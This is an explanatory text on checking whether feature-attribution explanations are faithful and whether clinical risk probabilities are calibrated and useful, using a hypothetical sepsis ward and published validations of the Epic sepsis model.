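An explanation can look right to nurses without reflecting how the model reached its output. Most nurses will accept an explanation that ranks lactate first, but they would find it just as convincing if the software ignored the model and printed "lactate" for every patient.

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, but that doesn't mean the model's reasoning is sound. For example, a faithful attribution for the old pneumonia models would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Only medical evidence can establish whether asthma actually lowers the risk.

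Hospitals also want explanations to expose faults that nobody suspects, but even a faithful explanation may not do that. If a model relies on the hour of a blood test, a faithful explanation might list the hour among forty small contributions, where a busy nurse would overlook it.

### Removing the inputs that the explanation names

If an explanation identifies the right inputs, changing them should change the output. The tester sets the highest-ranked inputs to their reference values, recomputes the output, and compares the drop with the effect of doing the same to other inputs. In the ward's model, replacing the patient's lactate and breathing rate with typical values lowers the output from 40% to 4.7%, more than replacing any other pair would, so an attribution that ranks these two highest passes. It would have failed if replacing a random pair had lowered the output as much.

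Researchers call this measure *comprehensiveness*. A related measure, *sufficiency*, keeps only the named inputs and checks how much of the output remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the hospital stores each lactate result in two fields and the model uses the higher value:

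| The explanation names | Output without that input | Output with only that input |
|---|---|---|
| One lactate field | 40% | 9% |
| Breathing rate | 20% | 5% |

The lactate field is the better explanation by sufficiency, but breathing rate is better by comprehensiveness, because the lactate result is stored in two fields and removing one does not change the score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test. Their example is the notice in which US lenders must give their principal reasons for refusing credit. A nurse who suspects that a reading is wrong needs comprehensiveness, which shows what the score would be without that reading.

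The result also depends on the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that changing this value changes how attribution methods rank for image models, so a vendor could choose one that favours its own method. Removing inputs can also create a record unlike any real patient's, and the output may fall for that reason alone. To avoid this, developers can delete the highest-ranked inputs from the training data, train a new model, and check whether accuracy falls further than after random deletions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one that produced the 0.40.

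Recent results vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on sets of equally accurate models. Both methods violated the paper's faithfulness test in 6% of cases on house prices. On wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP violated it in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined features inside a language model. It found a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 between SHAP scores and the size of the effect of altering a feature, and the scores did not reliably predict the effect's direction.

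### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. If it stays the same, it cannot be describing what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image model. They replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output end, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

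Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed the test, as did Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input. Its explanation still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had lost their trained weights, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions stopped matching the original almost at once.

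*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check can depend on the images used. Guided Backprop passed when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. A failure is therefore evidence about how a method behaves on the data tested.

Researchers still use this test, and now apply it to *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into many features that a person can try to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that automatic interpretability scores for these features were often similar for trained and random language models. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and partly random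 ones scored 0.87.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The tester explains B randomised models and counts how many of those explanations, k, score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If two of 99 randomised models produce explanations that match or beat the real one, p is 0.03. A low value shows that the method rarely produces explanations this good from noise, but the explanation may still be wrong. Sarpong and Commey list no published randomisation results for LIME or for the two forms of SHAP most suited to patient records, so a hospital would have to run the test itself.

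### Repeating the explanation

Many versions of SHAP and LIME draw random samples, so running the software twice on the same patient shows whether the samples were large enough. Changing the reference patients shows how much the explanation depends on the choice of reference patients. Retraining the model with a different seed shows whether the explanation depends on the seed.

In the spread ensemble of five sepsis models, the lactate contributed +1.6 in every version, while the antibiotic order contributed anything from −0.4 to +1.9. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, propose a test for whether such a ranking is settled. They designed it for importance averaged over a whole dataset, but the arithmetic also works for one patient. With M retrained models, and at least five, it is:

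Z = average lead / (standard deviation of the lead / √M)

Across the five versions, the lactate's lead over the antibiotic order is 2.0, 1.4, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.3. The average is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.94, so Z is about 1.86. That is below the usual limit of 1.96, so the order of the two is unsettled. The lactate leads the breathing rate by 0.6 in every version, so that ranking holds.

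A high Z would establish only the average ranking. With 25 versions and the same spread, Z would exceed 4, but about one version in five would still rank the antibiotic order first.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of inputs in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they prove that correlated inputs make this instability unavoidable. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and still put every input in order.

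They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 models. This reduced reversals to below 1%, and it shows interchangeable inputs as tied. But the average doesn't describe the single model that produced the 0.40 probability, so a hospital that displays averaged explanations should also display the averaged probability.

### Two inputs, two defensible answers

Correlated inputs make attributions ambiguous even for one fixed model. Suppose a model adds 1.5 to the log-odds for each standard deviation of breathing rate above average, and 0.5 for each standard deviation of pulse above average. A patient's breathing rate is 1 standard deviation above average and their pulse is 1.5 above, so together they add 2.25. Across patients, the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8.

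To calculate Shapley values, the software can replace a missing input with its average or with its expected value given the other input. The expected pulse is 0.8 given this patient's breathing rate, and the expected breathing rate is 1.2 given this patient's pulse.

| | Fill with the average | Fill with the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Only breathing rate known | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Only pulse known | 0.75 | 2.55 |
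| Both known | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| **Credit to breathing rate** | **1.5** | **0.8** |
| **Credit to pulse** | **0.75** | **1.45** |

With expected values, for example, the pulse adds 2.55 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, which averages 1.45. Both columns of credit add up to 2.25, but the main cause differs between them.

Replacing an input with its average shows how the model calculates its output, which suits a nurse who suspects a wrong pulse reading. Replacing it with the value expected given the other inputs shows how informative each finding is about the output. A fast pulse is highly informative because fast breathing usually accompanies it. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the inputs are independent.

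### When methods disagree

Data scientists commonly run several explanation methods and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always did this, and 21 had encountered explanations that conflicted. Most judged conflict by comparing the top inputs, their order and their signs. By that standard, the ward's LIME result (28, 20 and 19 points) agrees with its Shapley values (17, 11 and 10), because both put the inputs in the same order.

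Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and a form of SHAP was 0.90 over image regions, while the correlation between two gradient methods was 0.001 over single pixels. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or offered no way to decide.

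*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This reduces the conflict but doesn't show that the shared answer is right. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning, and adds that methods that agree closely can all be wrong.

### What an attribution cannot predict

Two models could both assign an attribution of +1.0 to a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute, compared with a typical rate of 17. In the first model, risk keeps rising with the breathing rate, while in the second it peaks at 21 and then falls. If the rate rose to 23, the first model's score would rise and the second's would fall, although their attributions at 22 were identical.

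Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect.

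The theorem also assumes that the model can take almost any shape, as a neural network can, and that the reference extends beyond the small changes in question. Under those conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing about how the model responds to a small change:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

In experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scored close to 1, the score a coin toss achieves, in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on images.

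Later papers have misreported the theorem. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. The theorem doesn't apply to a model restricted to fixed weights, such as the ward's model.

The remedy is to change the input and recompute the output. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of recalculations needed to detect whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%, provided the output never changes faster than the input. For a single input, five random trials detect such an effect with 92% probability, while testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 trials. A nurse's question about one reading therefore takes little computation to answer.

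### Planting a fault

To test whether explanations expose faults, researchers build models with known faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of prepubertal children, and a network trained to estimate bone age learned to rely on it. They also used stripes and a blurred background as marks, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark switched more than 85% of its predictions of other groups to the marked group, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

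Attribution maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but they also highlighted it in fault-free networks that did not use it. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur. When the inspected images did not contain the tag, the maps did not clearly show that the network was faulty.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate models for deployment from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who did not know about the possible faults gave faulty models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful, but not doubtful enough to reject the models. People rejected them only when they knew what to look for and had an explanation that tested for that concept by name.

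*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Newer work on medical images suggests that detection depends on the fault. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), explanations revealed that a skin-cancer model relied on rulers and plasters in the images, but altered brightness was harder to find.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cast doubt even on the visible cases. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three sets of pictures. A faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The AUC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated a dog, which shows that they had learned to rely on it.

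Five attribution methods gave the watermark about twice the average importance, whichever network they explained. The watermark's presence in the picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether it had been useful in training accounted for at most 3%. A highlighted watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a network relies on a shortcut.

The result is weaker evidence against faithfulness. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the contributions, which were the part of Integrated Gradients that had responded to training in the 2018 tests. For the networks trained without watermarks, AUC also fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had one. The watermark affected their outputs, so highlighting it was partly correct, even though they had learned no shortcut.

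The ward's developers could run the same kind of test on patient records. They would alter the hour of the blood test in one copy of the training data so that it predicts sepsis, and shuffle the hours in another. They would then train a model on each copy and change the hour and recompute the predictions, to confirm that only the first model, which has the planted fault, relies on the hour. A useful explanation would rank the hour near the top for the first model and near the bottom for the second.

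### The least an explanation should pass

Defenders of attribution accept much of this evidence but reject the conclusion that the methods are broken. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is correct behaviour unless researchers hide the reference or present the answer as the only correct one. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. Attributions have also been useful to developers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits with such methods have repeatedly uncovered hidden faults in accurate models.

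The defence is sound for a developer who chose the reference and the removal rule. A nurse chose neither, and may be asking something else. Before showing an explanation on the ward, the hospital should therefore require at least these checks:

| Check | When | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| State the reference, removal rule and model version | Every explanation | A developer can reproduce the numbers |
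| Remove the top inputs | Every explanation | The output changes more than after removing other inputs |
| Rerun the method and compare five retrained models | Every explanation | The top inputs and their signs stay the same |
| Randomise the weights | Every model version | Random models rarely produce an equally good explanation |
| Plant a fault | Every model version | The planted input ranks high in the faulty model and low in the sound one |

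If the five versions are the spread ensemble, the screen could list lactate first and breathing rate second, and mark the antibiotic order as an input on which the versions differ. If the method fails the randomisation test, the screen should show the 0.40 without an explanation.

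## Checking the probabilities against outcomes

An explanation can pass all of these checks even if the model assigns a 0.40 probability of sepsis to a group of patients in which only 25% develop it. Detecting that error requires counting how many of those patients develop sepsis.

Suppose a second hospital, also invented, runs the same model on 200 high-risk patients. To keep the arithmetic short, the model gives each patient one of two probabilities:

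| Predicted probability | Patients | Developed sepsis | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |

A *reliability diagram*, or calibration plot, graphs this table with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The point for 0.10 is on the diagonal, but the point for 0.40 is 0.15 below it. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because 25 cases in 100 are compatible with true rates from about 18% to 34%. A nurse at this hospital should read 0.40 as roughly 25%.

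Real models produce many probabilities, so researchers compare them with outcomes by sorting patients into 5 or 10 groups or fitting a smooth curve. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call the resulting plot, with confidence intervals, the key tool for assessing calibration. A model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and a single summary figure hides this. They advise against relying on significance tests because a small study can miss serious miscalibration, while a very large one will detect a trivial amount.

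A quicker check compares the total number of cases predicted with the number that occurred. The second hospital's model predicted 50 cases (10 + 40) and 35 occurred, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.70. Van Calster and colleagues give a real example, a model called ADNEX that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, it ranked tumours very well (AUC 0.91), but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

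High scores are the hardest to check because they are rare. To estimate how often the outcome occurs among patients scored 0.40, to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 patients with that score. If one patient in 200 receives it, the hospital must score about 74,000 patients to find them. Even then, 0.40 could be right on average but too high for younger patients and too low for older ones, so Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate plots for important groups.

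### Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. For the second hospital:

- Patients at 0.10: 10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1² = 9
- Patients at 0.40: 25 × 0.6² + 75 × 0.4² = 21
- Brier score: (9 + 21) / 200 = 0.150

Whether 0.150 is a good score depends on how common the event is. On the first ward, where 2% of patients develop sepsis, a program that printed 0.02 for everyone would score 0.020 without telling any two patients apart. At the second hospital, where 17.5% of patients developed sepsis, printing 0.175 for everyone would have scored 0.144, slightly better than the model.

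Splitting the score into three parts shows why:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the observed rate. Despite the name, a low value is good. Here it is (0² + 0.15²) / 2 = 0.011.

*Resolution* measures how far the groups' observed rates lie from the overall rate. Both groups' rates are 0.075 away from the overall rate of 0.175, so the resolution is 0.075² ≈ 0.006.

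*Uncertainty* depends only on how common the event is, and no model can change it. Here it is 0.175 × 0.825 = 0.144.

0.150 = 0.011 − 0.006 + 0.144

The rounded terms give 0.149, and the exact terms give 0.150. The model separates patients at 10% risk from patients at 25%, but it loses more by overstating the higher risk than it gains from the separation.

The split is exact because all patients in a group have the same probability. When a group mixes different probabilities, the split must also account for the variation within the group. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that one of the resulting terms can be positive or negative, so analysts can't treat it as a small error in a known direction.

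The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. If a patient develops sepsis, a prediction of 0.40 scores 0.92, a prediction of 0.02 scores 3.9, and a prediction of 0.001 scores 6.9. The Brier scores for the last two are nearly equal, at 0.96 and just under 1. The logarithmic score therefore suits a hospital that particularly wants to avoid confident mistakes. At the second hospital, both scores are slightly better for the constant than for the model, with logarithmic scores of 0.464 and 0.469 respectively.

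Both are proper scoring rules. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no classifications, usually is not, and relying on it can lead a hospital to the wrong choice. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy at the recommended threshold fell.

### Why calibration error depends on the bins

Vendors often summarise a reliability diagram with the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed rates, with each bin weighted by its number of patients. For the second hospital, the ECE is half of 0 plus half of 0.15, or 0.075.

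In a hypothetical third hospital, 25 of the 100 patients scored at 0.10 develop sepsis, and so do 25 of the 100 scored at 0.40. The scores are useless for distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. With two bins, both gaps are 0.15, and so is the ECE. With a single bin, the average prediction and the observed rate are both 0.25, so the ECE is 0.

*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, widening the bins can hide miscalibration but can't create it. Narrow bins are noisier. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients predictions close to 0.40, the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate will still average about 0.04 in a single bin, and about 0.12 if an analyst divides the patients into ten bins of ten.

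The number of bins affects some results more than others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that a language model's expected calibration error differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because most of its stated confidence fell on a few values such as 95 and 100. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested models that label each pixel of an image, and found that going from 20 to 50 bins barely changed most results and did not change the ranking of methods. Some researchers avoid bins by estimating a smooth curve, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) lists several ways to do so.

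For a surprising score, the ECE's weighting is a bigger problem than its bins. Suppose 0.5% of a ward's predictions are near 0.40 and the true rate among those patients is 25%. This error adds 0.005 × 0.15, or less than 0.001, to the ECE. The ECE could therefore look excellent even if the probability shown to the nurse was badly wrong.

### Recalibration

The second hospital can correct its model by showing 0.25 wherever the model gives 0.40. The reliability term then falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.139, which is lower than the score for the constant prediction. The AUC stays at 0.63 because the patients are still ranked in the same order.

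A model with many different outputs needs a formula. *Logistic recalibration*, which machine-learning researchers know in a similar form as Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

For the second hospital, a is −0.85 and b is 0.61. The formula leaves 0.10 unchanged, turns 0.40 into 0.25, and would turn 0.20 into 0.15. A b below 1 means the original predictions were too spread out. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never go down, so it can correct more irregular patterns of error, but it needs more data.

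A correction with two fitted numbers will match two groups perfectly even if it is wrong, so the hospital has to test it on new patients. Recalibration also can't identify which patients with a predicted probability of 0.40 are in the most danger, because that would take a better model or more information.

### The Epic sepsis model, version 1

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

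University of Michigan researchers tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at an alert threshold of 6, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised about seven false alerts for each true one.

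Part of the gap came from different definitions. One of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and they are a poor guide to the hour an illness began. That hour greatly affects the measured accuracy. The model caught 79% of cases when Kamran and colleagues counted every score up to discharge, but 38% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

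Results also varied between hospitals. The meta-analysis combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, but differences beyond chance accounted for 99.7% of the variation between results, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which also found large differences between hospitals.

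One of the worst results came from two emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Over the whole hospital stay, the figure was 31%, but in about half of those cases the alert came after the sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

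Responding to Kamran and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. There is some evidence for this. At one hospital system, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. However, this was a before-and-after comparison based on billing codes, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* warns that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

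### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 followed in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. In the validation by Wong and colleagues, each site used the threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
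| AUC per hospital stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC per prediction, 12 hours ahead | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

These results are better than version 1's but vary considerably between sites. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, but a larger share of the alerts in Oregon were true because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at recognising infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which are often more complicated. The Michigan and Oregon sites were specialist referral centres with many such cases.

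Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour (last row of the table). At Michigan, this removed almost a third of the sepsis cases, so the sensitivity of 60% applies only to the rest.

### Choices that decide the result

The table has two rows of AUCs because a model that rescores patients every 15 minutes can be right about a hospital stay but wrong about most of the hours in it. Tuttle and colleagues found an even wider gap in their three hospitals, where version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for each true one.

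The per-stay analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for those who did not. It therefore ignored any false alarms more than eight hours before sepsis began. Stays without sepsis were also much shorter, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for stays with sepsis, which left less time for false alarms. Using the highest score of the whole stay makes the model look worse, but Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the other effects outweigh this.

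These hospitals ran version 2 without local tuning, and the researchers averaged the AUCs for each hour after admission, so the 0.62 should not be taken as the AUC of version 2 in general. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an AUC of 0.84, calculated per prediction, for a locally trained version with an eight-hour horizon.

Whether to use results per stay or per prediction depends on the decision. Results per stay suit a decision that staff make once, such as whether to put a patient on a watch list. To decide whether to go to the bedside now, a nurse needs the results per prediction.

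Many hospitals also mute alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Part of the fall may be an artefact, if the simulation counted a muted alert as a miss even though staff had received a correct alert shortly before. Either way, a hospital should test its alerts with the muting rule switched on, because those are the alerts its nurses will receive.

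A sepsis model's AUC depends on how sepsis is defined, even if the scores stay the same. In the study of the locally trained model, which covered 198,494 encounters, the AUC per stay was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the common research definition, and 0.85 under the public health surveillance definition. The AUC also depends on the care setting. Under the research definition, with predictions eight hours ahead, it was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost all patients are seriously ill and harder to rank by risk. A vendor's average over all three settings would be too optimistic for the ward.

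An alert is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis. For version 1, Kamran and colleagues found that sensitivity fell to 20% when they counted only scores from before the first sign of suspicion. To check whether a lack of early data explained this, they built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders as inputs. Its AUC fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for version 1, so the lack of data probably explains only part of the decline.

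The official onset time can make a warning look earlier than it is. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the research definition. Readers of a short case description may be quicker to suspect sepsis than busy staff, but two of the four median warning times in the table are well below 7 hours. Wong and colleagues also measured the warning against the first relevant order by a clinician, which gave medians of 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

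Finally, an alert can change the outcome it predicts. It may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and because the research definition of sepsis requires both, the patient becomes more likely to meet it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since staff at their sites were receiving the alerts. They point out that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived, and that the sites had already used alerts from version 1.

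Successful treatment causes the opposite error by making a correct probability look too high. At the second hospital, 25 of the 100 patients given a probability of 0.40 developed sepsis. The model may overestimate the risk, or 40 patients might have developed sepsis if nurses who saw the score had not got treatment to 15 of them in time. In the second case, recalibrating to 0.25 would be dangerous, because staff might respond less urgently and prevent fewer cases.

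The outcome data alone can't distinguish these two possibilities. A hospital can avoid the problem by first running the model without showing its predictions to staff, as Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals did.

### Does acting on the score help?

A well-calibrated model can still be useless for a particular decision. *Decision-curve analysis* compares acting on the model's predictions with acting on every patient and with acting on none.

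It starts from the lowest risk at which the hospital would want to act, called t. A hospital that acts at 5% accepts up to 19 false alarms for each true one, so it treats a false alarm as one-nineteenth as bad as a missed case. In general the weight is t / (1 − t), and the *net benefit* per patient is:

true alarms / patients − (false alarms / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Acting on nobody has a net benefit of 0. For the second hospital, the other options compare as follows:

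| Act at a risk of | False alarms accepted per true one | Act on everyone | Use the original scores | Use the recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.179 | −0.036 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5%, every patient here is above it, so using the model is no better than checking everyone. At 20%, the model is useful. Its net benefit of 0.031 is equivalent to finding about three patients with sepsis in every 100 with no false alarms. At 30%, which might suit a treatment with serious side effects, the original scores do harm because they put 100 patients above the threshold when their real risk is 25%. The recalibrated scores correctly put nobody above it.

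A *decision curve* plots net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues insist that medical judgement about the harms should determine this range, and they criticise the common practice of picking the threshold that maximises a statistic such as sensitivity plus specificity.

The gain can be small even for an excellent model. ADNEX, which helps surgeons choose between more and less extensive operations, had a net benefit of 0.44 at its usual threshold of 10%. From the same figures, operating extensively on every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The difference was small because nearly half the women had cancer and the threshold treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

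Under the formula, alerts are better than no alerts only if their positive predictive value is higher than t. Tuttle and colleagues found 24 false alerts per true one, which would be too many for a hospital that accepts up to 19. In the study of the locally trained model, the positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold, and the model had a net benefit only at low thresholds. Its alerts could justify a closer look at a patient, but not a treatment that makes sense only when sepsis is more likely than not.

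The model's calibration error in that study was 0.05 under the research definition. A program that printed 0 for every patient would have had a smaller error, 0.029, because only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis.

### What a validation report has to contain

Most of these choices are invisible in a headline AUC. The main reporting standard for medical prediction models, TRIPOD+AI, covers many of them. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out its 27 items, which replace a version from 2015 and apply to machine learning and older statistical methods alike. Items that bear on an unexpected score include:

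| The report should state | What the ward can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The outcome, how and when the researchers assessed it, and the period predicted | Whether 0.40 refers to the event and the 24 hours the nurse has in mind |
| Treatments that patients received, and how the analysis handled them | Whether treatment may have changed the outcomes |
| How the analysis handled missing data | Whether it left out patients like this one |
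| Differences between the development and test data | Whether the test patients resemble the ward's |
| The number of patients and of events | Whether there were enough cases to check high scores |
| All performance measures and plots, with confidence intervals and results for key groups | Whether anyone checked calibration as well as ranking |
| Any variation between hospitals, if examined | How far to trust an average |
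| Any recalibration, and the results afterwards | Whether the published figures describe the version in use |

Van Calster and colleagues consider four measures essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event. TRIPOD+AI is less specific, mentioning discrimination, calibration and clinical utility only as examples of what to report.

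The standard doesn't prescribe how to validate a model, and none of its items specifically covers scores that change every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues followed it, as did the researchers who studied the locally trained model, although staff saw the alerts in only one of the two studies. Collins and colleagues say the checklist is not a tool for judging quality, and they refer readers to PROBAST, a separate method for assessing a study's risk of bias, for that purpose.

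## Checking the cases where operator and model disagree

Even a thorough validation report averages over everyone with a given score. The nurse's patient belongs to the narrower group of patients who scored 0.40 and did not worry the nurse. Suppose the first ward has records of 93 earlier patients who scored 0.40, and for each one a nurse noted, before seeing the score, whether the patient was a cause for concern.

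| Nurse's view | Patients | Developed sepsis | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| Concerned | 43 | 26 | 60% |
| All | 93 | 37 | 40% |

The model is calibrated at this score, since 37 of the 93 patients, or 40%, had sepsis. But among the patients whose score would have surprised the nurse, sepsis was only about half as common as the score implies. Both can be true because the nurse's view includes information that the score lacks, and the right estimate for this patient is about 22%. The nurse was right to find 0.40 too high, but 22% is still eleven times the ward's average of 2%.

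Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Among patients who scored 0.40, the nurse was unconcerned about 30% of those who developed sepsis (11 of 37) and 70% of those who did not (39 of 56):

P(sepsis, if unconcerned) = (0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 0.12 / 0.54 ≈ 22%

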